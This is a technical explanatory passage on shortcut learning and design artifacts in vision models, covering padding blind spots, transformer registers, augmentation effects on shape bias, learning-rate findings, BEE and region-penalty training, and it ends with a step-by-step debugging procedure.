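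Changing only the padding in the existing detector let it find lights in the old blind spot and made its scores nearly the same across the picture. Detection remained difficult at the right and bottom borders because the picture size still caused uneven padding.

The team then retrained the detector with mirror padding. The table gives average precision after training with each kind of padding. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, reaches the threshold.

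| Overlap threshold | Zero padding | Mirror padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 0.50 | 49.58% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| 0.90 | 0.007% | 0.02% |

Average precision rose by 3.0 points at the loosest threshold and 7.4 at the next, but these figures don't separate the effect of removing the lines from the effect of giving border pixels more influence. However, zero padding can make training and use up to 50% faster than alternatives such as mirror padding.

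For ImageNet classifiers, the team kept zero padding and added one row and one column of constant pixels to each picture, on randomly chosen sides. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

| Input | MobileNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 68.19% | 69.93% | 73.30% | 75.65% | 77.37% |
| 225 | 68.80% | 70.27% | 73.72% | 76.01% | 77.67% |

ResNet-50 gained 0.36 points, or about one picture in 280. The paper gives one figure for each network and size, without repeated runs, so it is unclear how much accuracy varies by chance. An appendix to the 2021 version of *Mind the Pad* lists another ResNet-50, also trained at 224 with zero padding, that reached 76.15%, which is higher than the network trained at 225. The strongest evidence that the gain is real is that all five networks improved. If the size made no difference, the chance of that would be 1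 in 32.

It is also uncertain whether the gain came from even padding. Alsallakh and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 at 226 pixels and saw no further improvement, which they take as evidence against input size alone explaining the gain. But by the arithmetic above, 225 and 226 both produce a final map 8 pixels wide, compared with 7 for 224. The larger map could have helped in both cases, as Mishkin and colleagues found for larger inputs to AlexNet.

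Circular padding, which fills each border with pixels from the opposite side, gave a result that fits the padding explanation better. ResNet-18 reached 70.28% with it at 224 pixels, almost exactly what it reached with zero padding at 225, and its final map was still 7 pixels wide.

### Filters that detect the border

Many trained networks contain filters that respond to the padding. *Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023) compared each filter's activity along the border with its strongest and weakest activity elsewhere. In a ResNet, a MobileNet and a GoogLeNet, between 1.7% and 2.7% of filters stood out at the border. A slightly looser cut-off raised the count in the ResNet from 81 to 193. When the researchers switched to a form of mirror padding, the example filters in the paper stopped detecting the border.

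Such filters provide a network with information about position in the picture. The network in the earlier example distinguished stars from moons by their position. A convolutional network without padding could not easily use that shortcut, but zero padding can make position available as a cue.

Leaving out the padding is not a good remedy. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compared networks with and without it and found the largest difference in accuracy near the border, where the networks without padding did much worse.

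### Stray patches in vision transformers

Large vision transformers have a different fault, which researchers also found by looking at internal maps. DINOv2 performs well on many tasks but did surprisingly badly with LOST, a method that uses a network's internal features to find objects without labels. Its predecessor, DINO, had worked well with LOST.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* traces the problem to the stray background patches mentioned in the discussion of AlexNet. The tokens for these patches have unusually large norms, where a token's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared values. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These large norms appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

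The researchers trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what they contained.

| Classifier's task | Ordinary patch | Stray patch |
|---|---|---|
| Name the patch's position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Name the type of aircraft in the picture | 17.1% | 79.1% |

A stray patch therefore contains little information about its own location and a lot about the whole image, which fits the idea that the network uses these patches as storage. Registers are extra tokens meant to take over that role. Each one starts from a learned value, passes through the layers with the patches, and is discarded at the end. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation. In networks trained with them, the large norms moved from the patches to the registers.

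*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* gets much the same effect in a finished network:

1. Run pictures through the network and record which patches have large norms.
2. Find the neurons in earlier layers that are most active, on average, at those patches. In one version of CLIP, fewer than ten seem to cause the large norms.
3. Add an extra token filled with zeros.
4. For each of these neurons, copy its highest activity to the extra token and set its activity to zero everywhere else.

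If a neuron's activity at four patches is 0, 9, 0 and 1, it becomes 0 at all four and 9 at the extra token. When the researchers set the neurons to zero without copying the large values to the extra token, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20%, so the network evidently needs those values somewhere.

The table gives the results for DINOv2. "Objects found" is LOST's score for locating objects in PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. The two studies used differently trained models, so only figures from the same study are comparable.

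| Study and model | Objects found | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, no registers | 35.3 | 84.3% |
| 2023, trained with registers | 55.4 | 84.8% |
| 2025, no registers | 32.2 | 86.3% |
| 2025, trained with registers | 56.2 | 86.7% |
| 2025, register added afterwards | 53.8 | 86.3% |

Registers don't help every model. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, training with registers lowered the object score from 38.8 to 37.1, and adding one after training barely changed it. DINOv2 with registers still scored below the original DINO's 61.9.

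Adding empty registers to a trained model may not be enough either. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that when developers tried this on a robot system and continued training, the stray patches did not change at first. The developers then edited the model's weights to move the storage into the registers, and the model's attention maps began to follow the objects and the robot's grippers.

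The explanation is also in dispute. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) agrees that registers reduce the large norms, but argues that these norms are not the root cause of the high scores on irrelevant background patches. If so, registers may remove one symptom of a wider problem.

Stray patches in an attention map can also make a sound model look as if it relies on a shortcut. If the map highlights a blank wall behind a cat, an engineer may conclude that the model recognises cats by the wall. *DEX-AR* (2026) compares such maps with gradient-based heatmaps, where the background patches disappear, and concludes that these patches do not cause answers such as "cat". The comparison uses selected examples, so an engineer should still change the wall and see whether the answer changes.

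### Faults of design and shortcuts in the data

Changing the training pictures can remove a shortcut, for example by showing cows on sand as often as on grass. Zero padding is part of the network's design, so more road scenes of the same kind would not remove it. The padding left lines in the feature maps even when the picture was blank.

The two kinds of fault can still interact. The detector learned the weights that turned the lines into a high background score, and it might have learned to compensate if it had seen many more traffic lights in that band during training. Padding can also provide the position cue that a shortcut in the data depends on.

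Average accuracy hides these faults for different reasons. A shortcut can raise the average on ordinary test pictures, as with the cows on grass. A blind spot lowers the average, but only in proportion to the share of objects in it. If a detector misses every light in a band that contains 4% of them and finds 90% of the rest, it finds 86.4% overall. An engineer who saw only that figure would probably blame small or blurred lights. The stray patches barely affected ImageNet accuracy because a model can name the main object without accurate information about each patch of background, but it needs that information to find the object's outline.

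Measuring accuracy separately for each part of the picture can expose a blind spot. *Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this for object detectors by counting only objects whose centres lie in a given zone. On PASCAL VOC 2007, one detector's average precision differed by 15.4 points between the inner and outer zones.

A gap like this can have causes other than padding. Zheng and colleagues found that moving objects towards the centre did not reliably improve detection, and they attribute the gap mainly to differences in how objects look near the border and in the middle. By contrast, moving the traffic light did restore detection, so an engineer who finds a weak zone can use the same test to check whether position is the cause.

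## How training settings decide which cue is learnt

The traffic-light detector's blind spot came mainly from a setting, zero padding. Settings can also change which cue a network relies on when several cues predict the label. To measure this, researchers keep the task fixed, change a setting, retrain the network, and test it on pictures where one cue is missing or misleading.

### Crops, colour changes, blur and noise

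Augmentation means altering the training pictures at random so that the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. ImageNet training usually includes random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the picture. A small crop of a cat may contain only fur, which shows the cat's texture but not its shape.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether such choices explain why ResNet-50 relies on texture. They trained it on ImageNet with different augmentations and measured its shape bias on the cue-conflict images. Each row of the table adds one change to the setup in the row above.

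| Augmentation | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour changes | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
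| Changes applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The share of answers that matched the shape more than tripled, so the networks did not just get worse at textures. The full set of changes lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 5.5 points. Colour changes alone did not lower it and brought most of the improvement on sketches. The changes in the last two rows raised shape bias by another 13.5 points without improving accuracy on sketches, so a higher shape bias is not always worth the lost accuracy on ordinary pictures.

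Hermann and colleagues also found that SimCLR, which learns without labels, had a shape bias of 37.0%, against 21.9% for a comparable network trained with labels. When they gave the network with labels SimCLR's augmentation and training schedule, its shape bias rose to 40.4%, so the difference probably came from the augmentation and not from learning without labels. Replacing convolution with attention hardly changed shape bias (20.2% against 23.2%).

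### Contradictory results on the learning rate

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white 4-by-4-pixel square to pictures from four standard datasets of small images, including handwritten digits and house numbers. The square's position indicated the class. They trained three kinds of network and compared their accuracy on test pictures with and without the square.

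Vision transformers, fully connected networks and convolutional networks all did almost perfectly with the square and much worse without it. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least. As with the stars and moons, the design of a convolutional network may make position harder to use.

A short follow-up under the same title, by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), added a cue based on the brightness of one region. It also tested transformers without positional encodings, the values that mark each patch's position in the image. These transformers did nearly as well as convolutional networks according to the results section, but ignored the real object almost entirely according to the abstract. The role of positional encodings is therefore unclear. Both papers show the size of the gaps only in charts, and Suhail and Sethi say they have not yet tested larger models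 and natural shortcuts.

In both papers, a higher learning rate made networks rely more on the planted cue. Their explanation is that fast training settles on whatever is easiest to learn. Two other studies found the opposite. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 16 broad ImageNet categories and got the highest shape bias at the highest learning rate that still trained reliably. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that high learning rates reduced reliance on shortcuts across many datasets, networks and training methods.

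The most likely reason for the disagreement is that only Barsbey and colleagues' training sets contained exceptions. The square always matched the class in Suhail and Sethi's pictures, but the cue was wrong in 2.5% or 10% of the training pictures in the artificial datasets that Barsbey and colleagues used. They attribute much of the benefit to these exceptions, which a network with a high learning rate mislabels with great confidence.

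Suppose a cue points to the wrong label in 25 of 1,000 training pictures, and a network that follows it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the other 975 and 0.01 on these 25. A picture's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 minus that probability. These values total 9.75 for the 975 pictures and 24.75 for the 25 exceptions, so the exceptions have more influence on the next weight update. If the cue were right in every picture, no picture would penalise the network for following it.

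Neither side tested this explanation by adding exceptions to Suhail and Sethi's pictures. Until somebody does, an engineer should try several learning rates and measure how much the classifier relies on the shortcut at each, because whether to raise or lower the rate may depend on the dataset.

### Cues that are reliable early in training

Exceptions also matter in the experiments by Park and colleagues, who varied how reliably a texture predicted the label in the first stage of training. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, and laid a faint pattern over each one. In a share *p* of the pictures, the pattern was the one assigned to the object's class. The information that the pattern carries about the label, in bits, is

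*I* = log₂ *K* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1)),

where *K* is the number of classes. With ten classes, this is 0 when *p* is 0.1, 1.72 when *p* is 0.75 and 3.32 when *p* is 1. Removing the last quarter of exceptions therefore nearly doubles the information.

After the first stage, Park and colleagues continued training on pictures in which the pattern strongly predicted the label. The table gives results on test pictures where the pattern belonged to the wrong class, averaged over two convolutional networks and three runs.

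| Matching patterns in first stage | Right answers | Answers matching pattern | Right answers, one epoch later | Answers matching pattern, one epoch later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |

Training with an unreliable pattern kept the networks from following it, but one epoch of training with a reliable pattern undid most of this effect. After 48 epochs, every network followed the pattern every time. A hospital could reintroduce a shortcut in the same way by fine-tuning a good classifier on its own tagged X-rays.

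Even the best network was right on only 30.5% of the conflicting pictures, where guessing gives 10%, so these networks had not learned the objects well. Testing a stronger model helps to separate weak learning from shortcut learning. Park and colleagues trained two versions of a new last layer on a frozen vision transformer. The first was trained with the right pattern on half the pictures, and the second with the right pattern on all of them, but with the pictures degraded. When pattern and object agreed, the first version scored 89.4% and the second 89.1%. When they disagreed, the first scored 72.5% and the second 3.7%. Degrading the pictures did not prevent the shortcut, because the pattern still predicted the label.

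### Wider pooling windows

Dilation spreads out the windows used in max pooling, so a window of three positions might cover 0, 2 and 4 instead of 0, 1 and 2. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, used dilation in a pretrained convolutional network, hoping that the network would combine information over larger areas and favour shape. They kept all the filters fixed and trained only a new last layer for each of six small datasets.

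To predict which datasets would benefit from dilation, they also proposed smoothing away each image's fine texture and measuring how similar the result is to the original, where 1 means no change. They recommend dilation when the average similarity is above 0.8.

| Dataset | Similarity after smoothing | Accuracy, normal pooling | Accuracy, dilated pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 53.6% |
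| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 58.7% |

The recommendation fits the texture and dog datasets, where dilation did harm. But accuracy rose on only two of the four datasets above the threshold.

Sawada and colleagues infer a shift towards shape from these accuracies, but the evidence is weak. The later filters were trained with normal pooling, so dilation may simply have disrupted them. In that case, the loss of accuracy would be largest on dog breeds, which come from ImageNet and which the pretrained network had probably already learned to tell apart. Testing both versions on cue-conflict images would show whether the preferred cue had changed.

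### Reading a shortcut from the weights

When engineers fine-tune a model such as CLIP on their own pictures, a misleading cue may match the correct label in every training and validation picture, so the model makes no mistakes that would reveal it. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEE, a method that looks for such cues in the model's weights instead.

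1. Add a last layer to CLIP with one list of weights per class, and set each list to CLIP's representation of the class name. Train only this layer on the new pictures.
2. Caption the training pictures automatically and extract phrases from the captions. Remove phrases that refer to one of the classes.
3. Compute a score for every remaining phrase *c* and class *k*: *s* = *w*ₖ · *c* − minⱼ(*w*ⱼ · *c*). Here *w*ₖ is the trained list of weights for class *k*, *c* is CLIP's representation of the phrase, and the minimum is over all classes.
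4. Sort the scores for each class and keep the phrases before the point where the curve bends most.

During training, the weights for "fire truck" move away from the name and towards anything that helps to recognise fire trucks in these pictures. Suppose the product of "firemen" with the class weights is 0.30 for "fire truck" and 0.05 for the least similar class. The score is the difference, 0.25, so "firemen" is suspect. If "outdoors" has a product of 0.20 with every class, it scores 0.

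Păduraru and colleagues tested the suspected shortcut cues found in a version of CLIP trained on ImageNet by generating 1,000 pictures for each of several descriptions and checking them by hand. The table shows three cases in which they added a suspected cue to a picture of an animal.

| Animal | Added cue | Animal recognised, without cue | Animal recognised, with cue | Predicted wrong label, with cue |
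|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | firemen | 100% | 5.3% | 93.4% "fire truck" |
| Mexican hairless dog | man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% "crossword" |
| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% "American lobster" |

None of these wrong labels appeared without the added cue. How often the network gave the expected wrong label is better evidence than the fall in accuracy, because a second subject may also make the animal smaller or partly hide it. For the Bernese mountain dog, more than half of the lost correct answers went to labels other than "lobster". Other ImageNet networks also did worse when firemen appeared with the peafowl. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%, but the comparison does not show how often it answered "fire truck".

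The scores can also guide training. Păduraru and colleagues removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the Waterbirds training set, so every remaining bird matched its background. They then penalised the last layer whenever a suspect phrase was closer to one class than to the other. If "lake" had a product of 0.3 with the waterbird weights and 0.1 with the landbird weights, the penalty would push both towards 0.2. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when they penalised random phrases unrelated to birds. On the celebrity photographs, it rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

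BEE is therefore better at naming a cue than at removing it. It can only name cues that captions mention and CLIP represents, so it would probably miss a faint watermark or an uneven border. It also depends on a language model to decide which phrases belong to a class. It doesn't need a clean network for comparison, unlike TextCAVs, which found hidden triggers in the SaTML competition.

### Penalising the network for using a region

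If an engineer knows where a misleading cue is, training can discourage the network from responding to that region. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this by adding a penalty to the loss:

*L* = −Σₙ log *p*ₙ + λ Σₙ Σ_d (*A*ₙ_d · ∂/∂*x*ₙ_d Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is the usual loss, where *p*ₙ is the probability of the correct label for picture *n*. In the second, *x*ₙ_d is pixel *d* of that picture, and *A*ₙ_d is 1 if somebody has marked the pixel irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly the pixel affects the sum, over all classes, of the logarithms of the class probabilities *ŷ*ₙₖ. The last term keeps the weights θᵢ small.

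Suppose a two-class network computes the log odds of the correct label as 3*t* + *h*, where *t* is the brightness of a tag pixel and *h* that of an object pixel. With *t* = 0.6 and *h* = 0.4, the log odds are 2.2 and the probability *p* of the correct label is 0.9. The derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to a pixel is (1 − 2*p*) times the pixel's weight, which is −0.8 × 3 = −2.4 for the tag. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (−2.4)² = 0.58, much more than the ordinary loss of 0.11. A network that computed 5.5*h* would give the same probability with no penalty, because the penalty covers only marked pixels and the object pixel is not marked.

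Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without the penalty, a small network classified 99.6% of the training pictures correctly but only 55% of the test pictures. The same network scored 96% on test pictures when trained and tested on digits without squares. Ross and colleagues report that the penalty overcame the problem.

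The method needs a mask for each picture it corrects. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues use a vision-language model to make the masks from an expert's short description of each class.

1. Choose the training pictures on which the classifier is most certain, since shortcuts tend to be easy to learn.
2. Make a heatmap for each one and divide the areas that raised the score into clusters.
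3. Give the model, here GPT-4o, the picture, the clusters and the description, and ask which clusters are irrelevant to the class.
4. Mark those clusters as irrelevant and continue training with the loss of Ross and colleagues.

The test used knee X-rays, with a tag showing the letter L or R on 50% of the images of healthy knees but only 2.5% of those of arthritic knees. Step 1 worked well, as 56% of the chosen pictures had a tag, compared with 25% of a random sample. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points on average over seven runs, without a loss in overall accuracy. With GPT-5 in place of GPT-4o, worst-group accuracy rose by 20 points.

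The method also raised worst-group accuracy on skin photographs, where coloured bandages were again common on benign lesions and rare on malignant ones. Last-layer retraining did not help in either experiment. Training on groups of equal size raised worst-group accuracy even more on the knee images, but it considerably lowered overall accuracy.

Correct masks may not account for all of the gain. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, only 42% of the clusters marked as irrelevant contained part of a tag, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, yet worst-group accuracy still rose by 9 points. Ross and colleagues note that reducing a network's response to all pixels can improve its performance on new data. A comparison with randomly placed masks would show how much the masks' location matters.

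Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with data science backgrounds to compare heatmaps before and after the correction. In 86% of cases, they found the later ones closer to what they expected. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, because the training directly penalised responses in the marked regions. A network can also avoid the penalty and still use the tag. For example, if its output jumps when the tag's brightness passes 0.5 and is otherwise flat, the derivative is 0 both with a bright tag and without one, but removing the tag still changes the answer.

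### Does another shortcut take its place?

Penalising a network for using one cue does not determine which cue it uses instead. Ross and colleagues demonstrated this with 5-by-5-pixel images in two classes. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify every image correctly, but the network learned the corner rule every time.

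Penalising the corners made the network switch to the top row. At intermediate penalty strengths, it used a mixture of both. When both places were penalised, it could only guess. Both rules were valid in this example, but in other cases a penalty could make a network switch from one shortcut to another.

A classifier penalised for using one cue may switch to another, and worst-group accuracy for the first cue may not reveal the switch. Suppose a cow classifier relies on grass, and a farm's watermark also agrees with the label in 90% of the pictures. After a penalty on grass, the classifier follows the watermark. It seems repaired because it scores 90% on test pictures where grass is unrelated to the label and the watermark agrees with the label as often as before, but it scores 0% on pictures where the watermark misleads.

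Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because two classes and *m* cues that are each present or absent give 2ᵐ⁺¹ groups, or 8 for two cues and 2,048 for ten. Restricting many cues at once is easier. In the skin photographs, GPT-4o marked everything outside the lesion as irrelevant, including shadows and reflections that nobody had listed. This leaves the network fewer places to find a replacement cue, but it can still use a misleading colour within the lesion.

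Ross and colleagues also use cue replacement to search for different cues that a network could learn. They train a network, mark the pixels it responds to most, train another with a penalty for responding to those pixels, and repeat until accuracy falls or the heatmaps stop changing. An expert can then compare several networks with similar accuracy that use different cues.

### A debugging loop

These experiments support a procedure that changes one thing at a time:

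1. **State a hypothesis.** Name the cue and the wrong label it should produce. A heatmap, a unit or a list from BEE can suggest it.
2. **Measure reliance.** Add or remove the cue and count how many answers change. Record the accuracy for each combination of class and cue as well.
3. **Change one setting.** This could be an augmentation, the learning rate, the share of exceptions or a penalty on a region.
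4. **Retrain.** Use several random seeds for both the old and the new setting, so that a lucky run doesn't look like an improvement.
5. **Measure again.** Use new pictures in which the cue misleads, together with ordinary pictures and a few other plausible cues.

bit-ml, the site of the team behind BEE, recommends a similar order: add the suspect concepts to test pictures, find out why they go with the label, and then add exceptions or rebalance the data. It suggests a penalty when exceptions are scarce.

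Suppose adding a tag to X-rays of 100 arthritic knees changes the network's answer from "arthritis" to "healthy" for 60 of them. After training with a penalty on the tag, adding it changes only 5 answers. If a dark border at the edge of the X-ray changed 4 answers before this training and changes 40 after it, the network now relies on the border as a shortcut, and the next penalty should cover both cues.
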